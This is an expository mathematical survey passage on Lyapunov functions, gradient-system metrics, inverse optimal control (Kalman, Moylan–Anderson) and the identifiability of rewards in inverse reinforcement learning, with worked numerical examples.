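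### Where an algorithm without a known function ends up

Robbins and Siegmund's theorem needs a suitable Y to start with. Benaïm (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, asked what happens without one. His motivation was a group of learning rules for neural networks whose average motion does not follow a gradient. The algorithm has the form

w_(n+1) = w_n + γ_n(H(w_n) + u_n),

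where H is the average direction of motion, u_n is the noise, and the steps γ_n tend to zero but have an infinite sum. One compares the algorithm with the flow of w′ = H(w), counting each step as γ_n units of time.

Over a stretch of time T that begins at step n, independent noise of variance σ² contributes a total variance of at most Tσ²γ_n, which tends to zero. Late in the run, the algorithm therefore follows the flow for long stretches with ever smaller errors, like one of Conley's chains. Benaïm proved that if the algorithm stays bounded and the noise over every such stretch tends to zero, the set of states it keeps returning to is connected and internally chain recurrent. This means that the flow maps the set onto itself and that chains that follow the flow with arbitrarily small jumps can lead from each state back to itself without leaving the set. For a connected set, this is equivalent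 to internal chain transitivity, which means that such chains also lead from each state to every other.

The words "without leaving the set" rule out some sets of chain recurrent states. Benaïm's example is a flow that, like Norton's second map, moves in one direction around a circle with two equilibria, so every state is chain recurrent. But a chain that starts halfway between the equilibria on one side can return only through the other side. The final set can therefore be a single equilibrium or the whole circle, but not one half of it.

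For independent inputs, the noise condition holds if the squares of the steps have a finite sum and the noise has bounded variance. If higher moments of the noise are bounded, the steps may shrink more slowly. With bounded sixth moments, for instance, steps of n^(−0.3) are allowed, although their squares have an infinite sum.

Benaïm and Hirsch (1996) prove a general form of the result's converse in *Asymptotic Pseudotrajectories and Chain Recurrent Flows, with Applications*. For every connected, internally chain-recurrent set, one can choose vanishing errors that make the algorithm settle on exactly that set. Strengthening the theorem therefore requires further assumptions.

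A complete Lyapunov function for the average flow is constant on the final set, since chains connect all the set's states. The function's value along the algorithm therefore converges, even though noise may raise it at any step. If some function strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibria, and the equilibria are isolated, the algorithm converges to one of them. Benaïm's corollary covers gradient algorithms, but it does not rule out convergence to an unstable equilibrium.

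### Converse theorems and certificates for random systems

Some random systems still have a function V that decreases along every path. For example, if a point moves steadily toward the origin while its angle changes at random, V can be its distance from the origin. *A converse Lyapunov theorem for almost sure stabilizability* proves a converse theorem for controlled systems with this strong kind of stability, in which noise can push the system along the level sets of V but not across them. Without that constraint, the usual condition is that V decreases on average, which corresponds to stability in probability.

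Osinenko and Yaremenko (2025), in *Some remarks on stochastic converse Lyapunov theorems*, study Markov chains in which a controller chooses actions. Given a rule for choosing actions that brings the state to its target with probability at least 1 − η, with a suitable bound on how fast, they construct a function that decays with at least that probability.

They also remark that the distance to the target almost surely tends to zero if its expectation does, which is false in general. Suppose a lamp is on (state 1) at step t with probability 1/t and off (state 0) otherwise, independently of the other steps. Its expected state tends to zero, but it almost surely comes on infinitely often because the sum of 1/t is infinite. The inference is valid if the distance never rises on average from one step to the next. The distance is then a supermartingale, so it almost surely converges, and its limit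 must be zero because its expectation tends to zero. A drift condition at every state therefore gives almost sure convergence as well as convergence of the average.

Computer scientists use the same functions to verify programs that make random choices. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the program's state whose average behaviour over one step proves something about whole runs, such as that the program terminates. Recent work aims to cover all ω-regular properties, the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can express, such as that every request eventually gets an answer. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) gives certificates for systems with polynomial equations and noise of any distribution. The paper describes these certificates as incomplete, like most earlier ones, so a system can have the property and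 still have no certificate of the required form.

For such a method, the converse theorem is completeness, and its proof again needs a function defined by the system's future behavior. One candidate is the probability, given the current state, that the rest of the run has the desired property. Some properties, such as visiting a given set infinitely often, do not depend on any finite beginning of the run. For these properties, *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) uses the fact that this probability stays the same on average from each step to the next. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents the first proof rules that are both sound and complete for all ω-regular properties of Markov chains on general state spaces.

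## How many Lyapunov functions one system has, and what they agree on (1964–2022)

A system with one strict Lyapunov function has infinitely many. Some differ only in scale, while others rank the same two states in opposite orders. Anyone who calls a Lyapunov function the system's implicit objective therefore needs to either justify choosing one function or keep only the comparisons on which all of them agree.

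### Functions that rank the same states differently

If V is a Lyapunov function with minimum zero, so are 10V and V², and both rank states exactly as V does. *Chain Recurrence For General Spaces* (2017) lists other ways to make Lyapunov functions from existing ones, such as adding two of them or taking the larger or smaller of the two at each state. The resulting functions can rank states differently from the originals.

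For a linear system, every positive definite Q gives a different Lyapunov function. In the first section, A = [[-1, 4], [0, -1]] and Q = I gave V₁ = 0.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 4.5x₂². If Q is instead diag(1, 4), V must fall at the rate x₁² + 4x₂². Only the last of the three equations changes, to 8q − 2r = −4, which gives P = [[0.5, 1], [1, 6]] and V₂ = 0.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 6x₂².

| State | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|
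| (3.2, 0) | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| (0, 1) | 4.50 | 6.00 |

V₁ is larger at (3.2, 0) than at (0, 1), while V₂ is larger at (0, 1). Both functions decrease along every trajectory, but this only fixes the order of states on the same trajectory, and neither of these states lies on the other's.

The quadratic 0.5x₁² + 2qx₁x₂ + rx₂², scaled so that the coefficient of x₁² is 0.5, is a strict Lyapunov function for this system exactly when r > 2 + 2q². Every such function is larger at (0, 1), where it equals r > 2, than at (1, 0), where it equals 0.5. This ordering depends on the functions being quadratic, and some non-quadratic Lyapunov functions for the system reverse it.

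To build one, take the ellipse V₁ = 1, which every trajectory other than the equilibrium crosses exactly once. Let T(x) be the time until the trajectory through x crosses it, counted as negative if it already has. Choose any positive continuous function h on the ellipse and set

W(x) = h(crossing point) · e^(T(x)), with W(0) = 0.

After a time s, T has decreased by s and the crossing point is the same, so W has been multiplied by e^(−s). W also tends to zero at the origin. The choice of h scales W separately on each trajectory. If h is large enough where the trajectory of (1, 0) crosses the ellipse, and small enough where the trajectory of (0, 1) does, W is larger at (1, 0) than at (0, 1).

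The same construction works in the basin of any asymptotically stable equilibrium of a smooth equation, with a level surface of a suitable Lyapunov function in place of the ellipse. All Lyapunov functions of such an equilibrium therefore agree only that the equilibrium is lowest and that later states on a trajectory are lower than earlier ones.

### Choosing the rate of descent

The function W falls at the rate W, but almost any other rate is possible, even for systems with several attractors or with cycles. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022) proved this in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* for a smooth equation on an open set of n-dimensional space. For any compact set K of states that are not chain recurrent, and any smooth negative function g defined near K, there is a complete Lyapunov function whose orbital derivative equals g everywhere on K.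 This Lyapunov function is as smooth as the equation and g.

Their proof first changes the speed of the flow, which reduces the problem to a constant rate of −1. They cover K with finitely many "flow boxes", each a bundle of neighbouring trajectories followed for a limited time. They then multiply a smooth complete Lyapunov function by a constant large enough that it falls very fast in and around the boxes. Inside a box, they replace it with a function that falls at rate 1. The new function is higher than the old one where trajectories leave the box, so it can drop steeply afterwards until it rejoins the old one. They treat the boxes from the highest level down, so that no correction spoils a box already finished.

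The restriction to K matters because a function that falls at rate 1 can diverge at an equilibrium. For x′ = −x, such a function has the form ln|x| plus a constant, which tends to minus infinity at the equilibrium because solutions do not reach it in finite time. The function is bounded on the states with |x| between 0.1 and 10, but the rate still does not determine it there, since the constant can differ between positive and negative x.

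The rate at which a Lyapunov function falls can be read as a cost per unit of time, so one can choose the cost of each state in K first and then find a Lyapunov function to match. Observing the system, however closely, therefore does not reveal which states in K have higher costs. Similarly, many different costs and rewards can make the same rule of action optimal, as the next section discusses.

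### The order that every function respects

When a system has several equilibria or cycles, its Lyapunov functions also agree on some pairs of states that no single trajectory connects. In the 1960s, Joseph Auslander began to study what these functions have in common. He defined the generalized recurrent set as the union of the orbits along which every continuous Lyapunov function is constant (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026, *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*). He characterized this set using prolongations. The prolongation of a state x contains every state y such that trajectories starting arbitrarily close to x pass arbitrarily close to y. *Prolongations and stability in dynamical systems* (Auslander and Seibert, 1964) traces the idea of prolongation to Poincaré and Bendixson.

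Prolongations do not always link up: y may be in the prolongation of x, and z in that of y, without z being in that of x. *Dynamical Systems* (2023) therefore uses the smallest relation that contains the dynamics, links up and keeps limits. For a flow, say that x leads to y if this follows from three rules:

- Every state leads to itself and to all its future states.
- If x leads to y and y leads to z, then x leads to z.
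- If states xₙ lead to states yₙ, with xₙ tending to x and yₙ to y, then x leads to y.

In Ethan Akin's form of Auslander's theory, the theorem for a flow on a compact metric space is that x leads to y exactly when V(x) ≥ V(y) for every continuous function V that never rises along trajectories. In *Generalized recurrence, compactifications, and the Lyapunov topology* (2010), Akin and Auslander study generalized recurrence on locally compact spaces as well, for both maps and flows.

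One direction is immediate, because for any such V the relation V(x) ≥ V(y) obeys all three rules and so holds whenever x leads to y. For the other direction, suppose x does not lead to y. The set of states that x leads to is closed, and so is the set of states that lead to y. These two sets have no state in common, by the second rule. A theorem of Leopoldo Nachbin on ordered spaces then gives a continuous function that never rises along trajectories and is 0 on the first set and 1 on the second, so its value is lower at x than at y.

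If neither of two states x and y leads to the other, the theorem gives one Lyapunov function with a lower value at x and another with a lower value at y. Lyapunov functions as a whole therefore do not rank the two states, and any difference between the values at x and y under a single function reflects the choice of function.

For x′ = x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, all Lyapunov functions rank the states in the same order, apart from ties, because one state in every pair leads to the other. This includes pairs containing 0. States just above 0 lead to 1, so by the third rule 0 does too, although a system at 0 never moves. For x′ = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, the unstable equilibrium at 0 leads to both ends, but neither end leads to the other. Some Lyapunov functions are lower at 1 and others at −1, so a deeper minimum at 1 would not mean that the system tends towards 1 more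 than towards −1.

This order is finer than the one that Conley's chains define. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a circle with an arc of equilibria, where every other point moves clockwise. A chain can cross the arc by small jumps, so every state is chain recurrent and every complete Lyapunov function is constant. In the finer order, an equilibrium inside the arc leads only to itself, so other continuous functions can decrease along the moving part and increase across the equilibria. These functions depend on the equilibria being exactly at rest. If the points of the arc drift clockwise, however slowly, every state leads to every other and only constant functions remain. A small change to the flow cannot make the chain-recurrent set suddenly grow in this way.

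Limiting how steep the functions may be also changes what they agree on. In 1978, Robert Easton introduced strong chain recurrence, which requires the sum of the jumps in a chain to be small, not just each jump. Albert Fathi and Pierre Pageault later proved that, for an invertible continuous map of a compact space, a state is strongly chain recurrent exactly when every Lyapunov function of bounded slope stays level there. Unlike ordinary chain recurrence, strong chain recurrence depends on the choice of distance. Suppose a flow on a circle fixes a Cantor set and moves all other points clockwise. If the Cantor set has positive total length, a Lyapunov function of bounded slope can increase across it. If its length is zero, only a function of unbounded slope can, so every Lyapunov function of bounded slope is constant. The states that are strongly chain recurrent for every choice of distance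 make up Auslander's generalized recurrent set.

### Steepest descent under a suitable metric

In the linear example at the state (1, 1), the system moves along (3, −1), while the steepest descent of V₁ is along (−3, −11). The angle of 87 degrees between them suggested that the system was not really minimizing V₁. But angles depend on how one measures distance. A metric assigns to each state x a symmetric, positive definite matrix G(x), and a small step v then has squared length v·G(x)v. The direction of steepest descent becomes −G⁻¹∇V, so a system follows the steepest descent of V if

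G(x)f(x) = −∇V(x).

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that such a metric exists away from the equilibria if f is continuous and V is continuously differentiable and falls strictly wherever f is not zero. Together with the converse theorems, this implies that the system is a gradient system on the basin of every asymptotically stable equilibrium, excluding the equilibrium itself.

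At each state, the velocity f crosses the contour of V downwards. The metric is defined so that f is perpendicular to the contour and its squared length equals the rate at which V falls. Distances along the contour can be chosen freely, as long as they vary continuously.

For V₁ at (1, 1), one such matrix is G = [[5, 18], [18, 65]]. Multiplying it by (3, −1) gives (−3, −11), as required. Under G, the squared length of the velocity is 2, the rate at which V₁ falls. All solutions have the form [[a, 3a + 3], [3a + 3, 9a + 20]] with a > 4.5, and all distort ordinary distance heavily. The least distorting, at a = 11, makes a step in one direction count as 36 times as long as an equal step at right angles to it.

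With ordinary distance, the same velocity looks very different. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, write systems with a Lyapunov function as x′ = L(x)∇V(x), where L may contain an antisymmetric part that moves the state along the contours of V without changing its value. At (1, 1), their formula gives

L = (1/130) · [[−2, 36], [−36, −2]].

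The −2 entries produce the descent, and the 36 and −36 entries produce the sideways motion. Only 0.18 of the system's speed of 3.16 is directly downhill. The metric therefore determines whether the system "descends as steeply as it can" or "mostly goes sideways", and the 2012 theorem uses a metric chosen to make the first description true. The theorem's only substantial assumption is that V falls.

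### Where the construction fails

At an equilibrium, this freedom runs out. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of f there, and H the matrix of second derivatives of V. Suppose that G is continuous at the equilibrium. To first order, the equation Gf = −∇V then becomes

G(0)J = −H.

Since H is symmetric, G(0)J is too. As in Dietert's proof for Markov chains, J is then symmetric in coordinates that are orthonormal under G(0). The linear part of a gradient system is therefore diagonalizable with real eigenvalues at every equilibrium, whatever the function and the metric.

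A stable spiral fails this test because its eigenvalues are complex. So does a pendulum with light friction. Near the hanging position it obeys θ′ = ω, ω′ = −θ − bω, whose eigenvalues are complex for b < 2. The pendulum is a gradient system away from its equilibria, but no continuous metric and function make it one on a region that includes the hanging position. Bárta proves the general result for complex eigenvalues and twice continuously differentiable functions in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, and notes that second-order equations with damping often behave this way.

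The matrix A fails for the other reason. Both its eigenvalues are −1, but its eigenvectors all lie along the x₁ axis. Direct calculation also shows this. If G(0) = [[a, b], [b, c]], the off-diagonal entries of G(0)A are 4a − b and −b, which are equal only if a = 0. But a is the squared length of a unit step along x₁, so it must be positive.

This failure is visible near the origin in the metric G for V₁. The equation Gf = −∇V₁ requires the top left entry of G to be 1 on the positive x₁ axis and more than 4.5 on the diagonal through (1, 1). Both requirements hold at every distance from the origin, so G has no limit there. The form x′ = L∇V avoids this problem because L need not be symmetric. For V₁, the constant matrix L = [[−3.4, 1.2], [0.4, −0.2]] works at every state, including the origin.

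When the linear part passes the test, whether a metric exists still depends on V. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) gives the example x′ = −x with V = x⁴. In one dimension, the metric is a single positive function g(x). Solving −x = −4x³/g(x) gives g = 4x², which is zero at the equilibrium and so is not a metric there. With V = x², g is the constant 2. The two functions rank all states identically, since x⁴ is the square of x², but only x² makes the system a gradient system on the whole line.

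In the bachelor's thesis *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points* (2014), Bílý looked for conditions under which the 2012 metric extends continuously to an isolated equilibrium. In *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (2022), Brooks and Maas considered a system with a single equilibrium at the minimum of V, assuming that H is invertible and some mild smoothness. They proved that a smooth metric exists if and only if V strictly decreases along solutions everywhere else and −J is symmetric and positive in the inner product defined by H. For a Markov chain and relative entropy, the condition on J is reversibility, which recovers the results of Maas and Dietert from the previous section.

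### What a cost predicts without a metric

Neuroscientists often propose that the brain minimizes some cost and derive a learning rule by gradient descent. Surace and colleagues object that a cost alone does not predict which path the system takes to a minimum, because the path also depends on the metric. Choosing a metric in a space with n dimensions means choosing n(n + 1)/2 functions, or 500,500 functions for 1,000 synaptic weights.

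The usual rule, which sets each variable's rate of change to minus the partial derivative of the cost, hides this choice. Surace and colleagues illustrate this with the cost (x − 1)² for a positive quantity x that starts at 2. With x as the variable, the rule gives x = 1 + e^(−2t). With √x as the variable, it gives x = 1/(1 − ½e^(−8t)). After 0.25 units of time, x is 1.61 in the first case and 1.07 in the second, although each value of x has the same cost in both. In two or more dimensions, the path can change as well as the timing, which they compare to a mountaineer planning the steepest route on a map that someone has secretly sheared.

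For example, in 2007 a researcher derived a rule from an objective for how a neuron adjusts two parameters of its response, using ordinary distance between parameter values. In 2013, other researchers used the same objective with the Fisher information metric, which measures how much a change in the parameters alters a probability distribution, and predicted different dynamics.

The 2012 theorem strengthens the objection. If a continuous motion lowers V everywhere except at the equilibria, then away from the equilibria it is the steepest descent of V under some metric. Saying that a system follows the steepest descent of V under an unspecified metric therefore implies only that V falls.

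A simple metric at the equilibrium does not determine a unique objective either. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (Mangesius and Delvenne, 2015) studies networks of agents that each hold a number and move it towards their neighbours' numbers. Suppose three agents stand in a row and each changes its number at a rate equal to the sum of its differences from its immediate neighbours. With ordinary distance, the system follows the steepest descent of half the sum of squared differences between neighbours. With another constant metric, on the set of states with a given average, it follows the steepest descent of half the sum of squared distances from that average. Both functions are natural measures of disagreement, but they rank some states in opposite orders.

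| State | Disagreement between neighbours | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, −1, 0.5) | 2.25 | 0.75 |

Mangesius and Delvenne generalize the second function by replacing the square with any smooth, strictly convex function, and find a metric for each. Bárta gives a similar pair of functions for the heat equation, with temperature in place of the agents' numbers.

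If the metric is known independently, the equation ∇V = −Gf either determines V up to an added constant or has no solution. With ordinary distance, the consensus system minimizes the disagreement between neighbours, but the system with matrix A does not follow the steepest descent of any function, because A is not symmetric. Surace and colleagues suggest that in biology a metric could come from the energy needed to change each variable. They discuss a model of how synapses adjust the amount and probability of transmitter release. The available measurements fit ordinary distance, after suitable scaling, but are probably too few to rule out a metric based on energy.

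## When a convergent rule is optimal for some cost (1964–2026)

A Lyapunov function describes how each state relates to the states that come after it, while optimality depends on what the system could have done instead. For example, the motion x′ = −0.5x may come from a system x′ = u with the control rule u = −0.5x, or from a system x′ = x + u, which drifts away from zero without control, with the rule u = −1.5x. The trajectories are identical, and x² falls along them in both cases. But if the cost per unit of time is qx² + u² with q ≥ 0, the first rule is optimal for q = 0.25, while the second is not optimal for any q.

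### The Bellman equation with and without a choice

Let the system obey x′ = f(x, u), where u is the control, and let c(x, u) be the cost per unit of time. A rule κ sets u = κ(x) at each state. Its value function V, the total future cost from each state, satisfies

c(x, κ(x)) + ∇V(x)·f(x, κ(x)) = 0,

so V falls exactly as fast as the system pays the cost. For an optimal rule, the Bellman equation is

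min over u of [c(x, u) + ∇V(x)·f(x, u)] = 0,

with κ(x) attaining the minimum. The first equation involves only the control that the rule uses. The second also implies that no other control could reduce the future cost by more than it costs now.

For example, take x′ = x + u with cost 3x² + u². Under the rule u = −kx, the state decays to zero if k > 1, and the value function is

V(x) = (3 + k²)x² / (2(k − 1)).

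This is a Lyapunov function for every k > 1. It equals 5.25x² for k = 1.5 and is lowest at k = 3, where it equals 3x². With V = 5.25x², the expression in the Bellman equation is smallest at u = −5.25x, so the rule with k = 1.5 is not optimal even by its own value function. Switching to k = 5.25 and repeating the calculation gives k = 3.60, then 3.07, converging to 3, the only k > 1 that the calculation leaves unchanged.

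An optimal value function is a Lyapunov function if it is finite, smooth, and zero only at the target, and if the cost is positive everywhere else. Abedinpour Fallah and Rodrigues solved directly for the optimal control of a wheeled robot, then found the value function and showed that it is at least a local Lyapunov function.

When future costs are discounted, an optimal rule may not converge. Suppose the system is x′ = x + u, and the cost 0.25x² + u² at time t is weighted by e^(−2t). The optimal rule is then u = −0.5x. Under this rule, any nonzero state grows forever, and so does the value function 0.5x², because driving the state to zero would take more control early on, which would add more to the discounted total than it would save later.

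### Kalman's inverse problem

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman reversed the usual problem by starting with a rule and looking for all the costs for which it is optimal. He considered only linear systems with a single control, linear rules, and quadratic costs with constant coefficients.

For x′ = x + u, the answer follows from an identity. For every k,

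(k² − 2k)x² + u² = (u + kx)² − (kx²)′,

where the last term is the rate of change of kx² along the trajectory. If the control brings x to zero, this term contributes kx(0)² to the total cost, however the state gets there. Only the squared term is left to minimize, and the rule u = −kx makes it zero. The rule is therefore optimal for qx² + u² with q = k² − 2k, among controls that bring the state to zero.

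Every k above 1 stabilizes the system, but q is nonnegative only for k ≥ 2. For k = 1.5, q would have to be −0.75, so being farther from the target would lower the cost. At k = 2, q is zero and the cost depends only on effort. Doing nothing would have zero cost, so k = 2 is optimal only among rules that bring the state to zero.

Kalman's general condition is about frequencies. Cut the feedback loop, feed in a control signal that oscillates at frequency ω, and subtract the signal that comes back around the loop. The ratio of this difference to the original signal is the return difference. A stabilizing rule is optimal for a cost in Kalman's class exactly when the return difference has absolute value at least 1 at every frequency. In the example, its absolute value is

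√((ω² + (k − 1)²) / (ω² + 1)),

which is at least 1 at all frequencies if k ≥ 2, and only 0.5 at ω = 0 if k = 1.5.

Kalman linked this to an older view that feedback reduces the effect of variations in a system's components. Suppose a steady push d acts on the example, so that the state settles at the equilibrium d/(k − 1). If the coefficient of x is 1% larger than expected, the equilibrium is about 2% further from zero for k = 1.5, but only about 1% further for k = 2. Without feedback, the equilibrium is unstable, but it would also shift by about 1%. Feedback with k = 1.5 therefore stabilizes the system but makes its equilibrium more sensitive to errors in the model than it would be without feedback.

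Finding all the suitable costs is harder with several controls. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) reports that no analytical solution is known for finding every pair of state and control weights that makes a given stabilizing linear rule optimal.

### The answer depends on the costs allowed

For any k, the cost (u + kx)² is zero when the controller follows the rule u = −kx and positive otherwise, so that rule is optimal. This holds even for k = 0.5, under which the state grows without bound. The value function is zero everywhere, so it is not a Lyapunov function even when the rule converges. Without any limit on the costs, every rule is optimal for some cost, so knowing that a particular rule is optimal for some cost tells us nothing about it.

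Some less contrived costs also make more rules optimal than Kalman's cost does. The table shows which values of k are optimal for x′ = x + u. Except in the last row, the comparison is again limited to controls that bring the state to zero.

| Cost per unit of time | Optimal rules u = −kx |
|---|---|
| qx² + u², q ≥ 0 | k ≥ 2 |
| qx⁴ + u⁴, q ≥ 0 | k ≥ 4/3 |
| qx² + (x + u)², q > 0 | k > 1 |
| (u + kx)² | every k |

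The rule with k = 1.5, which failed Kalman's test, is optimal for the cost 1.6875x⁴ + u⁴, with value function 3.375x⁴. With pth powers in place of fourth powers, the threshold is p/(p − 1), which approaches 1 as p grows, so every k > 1 is optimal for some cost that penalizes only distance and effort. The cost in the third row penalizes speed instead of effort, which makes the problem equivalent to one for the system x′ = u. Kalman's condition thus tests whether a rule is optimal for a quadratic cost on state and effort, and a rule that fails it may still be optimal for another reasonable cost.

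One rule can be optimal for several costs. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) gives the example of always choosing the action a = 0, which minimizes both a² and a⁴.

### Nonlinear rules

Moylan and Anderson extended the inverse problem to nonlinear systems in *Nonlinear regulator theory and an inverse optimal control problem* (1973). Consider x′ = f(x) + g(x)u with the rule u = −κ(x) and a cost m(x) + u², where m is never negative. If the rule is optimal with a smooth value function V, the Bellman equation implies that under any control u, optimal or not,

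V′ = (u + κ(x))² − u² − m(x).

If the system starts at the equilibrium, V starts at zero and cannot become negative. Integrating over any period therefore gives

∫(u + κ(x))² dt ≥ ∫u² dt.

Here u + κ(x) is the control signal minus the signal returned by the loop, so the inequality is Kalman's condition stated without frequencies. Under suitable assumptions about the system, it is also sufficient for optimality.

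Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović started from a control Lyapunov function instead of a rule. This is a function that some available control can make decrease at every state other than the target. It is robust if the control can do this despite any disturbance within given limits. *Generating a robustly stabilizable class of nonlinear systems* (2021) summarizes their result that every robust control Lyapunov function solves the optimality equation of a meaningful game. In this game, the control is chosen to minimize a cost and the disturbance to maximize it. The optimal control can be computed directly from the function, without solving the equation.

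*Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) gives an example of a "meaningful" cost for a unicycle, which can drive forwards or backwards and turn but cannot slide sideways. The paper starts with a function V and sets each of the two controls, driving and turning, in proportion to how fast that control would make V fall. For any positive constants of proportionality, the resulting rule stabilizes the unicycle and minimizes a cost that is zero at the target with the controls at rest, and positive otherwise. The cost penalizes driving more heavily the closer the unicycle is to the target position, and infinitely at that position.

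All positive proportions work because a unicycle, like the system x′ = u, does not move unless driven. For x′ = u, the rule u = −kx is optimal for the cost k²x² + u² at every k > 0. In the system x′ = x + u, the control also has to counteract drift, which is why the threshold there is k ≥ 2.

In these designs, the engineer chooses V and the rule first and derives the cost from them, partly because optimality can guarantee a safety margin. For instance, a rule with k ≥ 2 still stabilizes x′ = x + u if a fault reduces its strength by less than half. The rule does minimize the derived cost, but nobody needs to have cared about that cost beforehand.

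### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually on the assumption that it acts optimally or nearly so. A reward is a cost with the opposite sign, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ < 1.

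Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. They also include a reward that is positive for the observed action and zero for any other, much like the cost (u + kx)² above. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which gives a single answer but does not show that it is the agent's actual reward.

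Even a reward that is not degenerate has many equivalents. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, considered adding

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, each term γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s′) of the next step, so the discounted sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does after the starting state s₀. This potential-based shaping therefore never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change to it is safe in every environment. The term (kx²)′ in the identity for x′ = x + u cancels in the same way.

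Kalman's linear problem has this ambiguity too. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) finds it when there are fewer controls than state variables and the running and final costs can vary independently. For example, if a cart's control is its acceleration, adding twice its position times its velocity to the running cost and subtracting its squared final position from the final cost changes the total only by its squared starting position. The control cannot affect the starting position, so the cart's behaviour cannot reveal the change. The paper also gives a criterion for when the cost is unique, if the final cost is a known multiple of the running cost and the scale is fixed.

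### What several environments identify

An exactly optimal policy reveals which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore studied agents that also receive a bonus for randomness, λ times the entropy of their choice. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions more often, so its policy π reveals differences in value. Cao and colleagues nevertheless prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π optimal with v as its value function:

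r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where the expectation is over the next state s′. With n states and m actions, the reward consists of nm numbers. The policy determines only n(m − 1), because the probabilities at each state add up to 1. The other n are the values of v.

For example, suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, A and B, and tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stay or switch rooms. Its discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. Both of the following rewards explain its behaviour perfectly.

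| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| move from A to B | 0 | −9 |
| stay in B | 0 | 1 |
| move from B to A | 0 | 10 |

An agent with reward 1 is indifferent. An agent with reward 2 gets a large penalty for entering B and a large bonus for leaving it, but these cancel exactly after discounting, so the two agents behave alike and nobody can tell their rewards apart. If the discount factor drops to 0.5, the first agent keeps tossing the coin, but the second leaves B 98% of the time and enters it from A only 2% of the time.

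In this example, the agent's policies at the two discount factors determine its reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues prove this for any two settings that share a reward but have discount factors or transition probabilities different enough to separate immediate rewards from the value of future states. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

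It may be unnecessary to identify the reward fully. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes each kind of data by its invariances, the changes to the reward that even infinite data cannot reveal, and each use of a reward by the changes that do not affect the result. The ambiguity does not matter if every change hidden from the data is also harmless for the intended use. In the two-room example, the choice of reward does not matter for reproducing the agent's behaviour at discount factor 0.9, but it does for predicting its behaviour at 0.5.

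For a fixed environment with a finite horizon, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to events that never happen, even in very general state and action spaces. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates one of the compatible rewards, chosen by least squares. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 result that a learned reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

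*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) pursues a weaker goal in a setting with several agents. It looks for a reward that would lead a player to respond to its opponent approximately as the true reward would. Observing a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for this goal.

### Reward and planning ability

All these theorems assume that the agent optimizes its reward, apart from a known kind of randomness. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and tries to recover the reward and the planner from it.

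For every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, since a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. The rule u = −1.5x, for instance, could belong to a controller that minimizes 1.6875x⁴ + u⁴. It could also belong to one that correctly computes the optimal gain for 3x² + u², k = 3, but applies only half that control. Observing more environments does not help, because the planner can account for the behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy someone chooses on the agent's behalf, there is a possible reward for which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

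Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and consider three degenerate explanations:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for any other, and greedily maximizes it.
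- The agent has the negative of that reward and greedily minimizes it.

Any planner and reward that explain the policy also provide a program for it, which applies the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn this program into any of the three explanations, so in a programming language that can express these steps briefly, all three are almost as simple as the simplest explanation. Similarly, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it again adds very little length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an agent that is good at getting what it wants from one that is equally good at getting the opposite.

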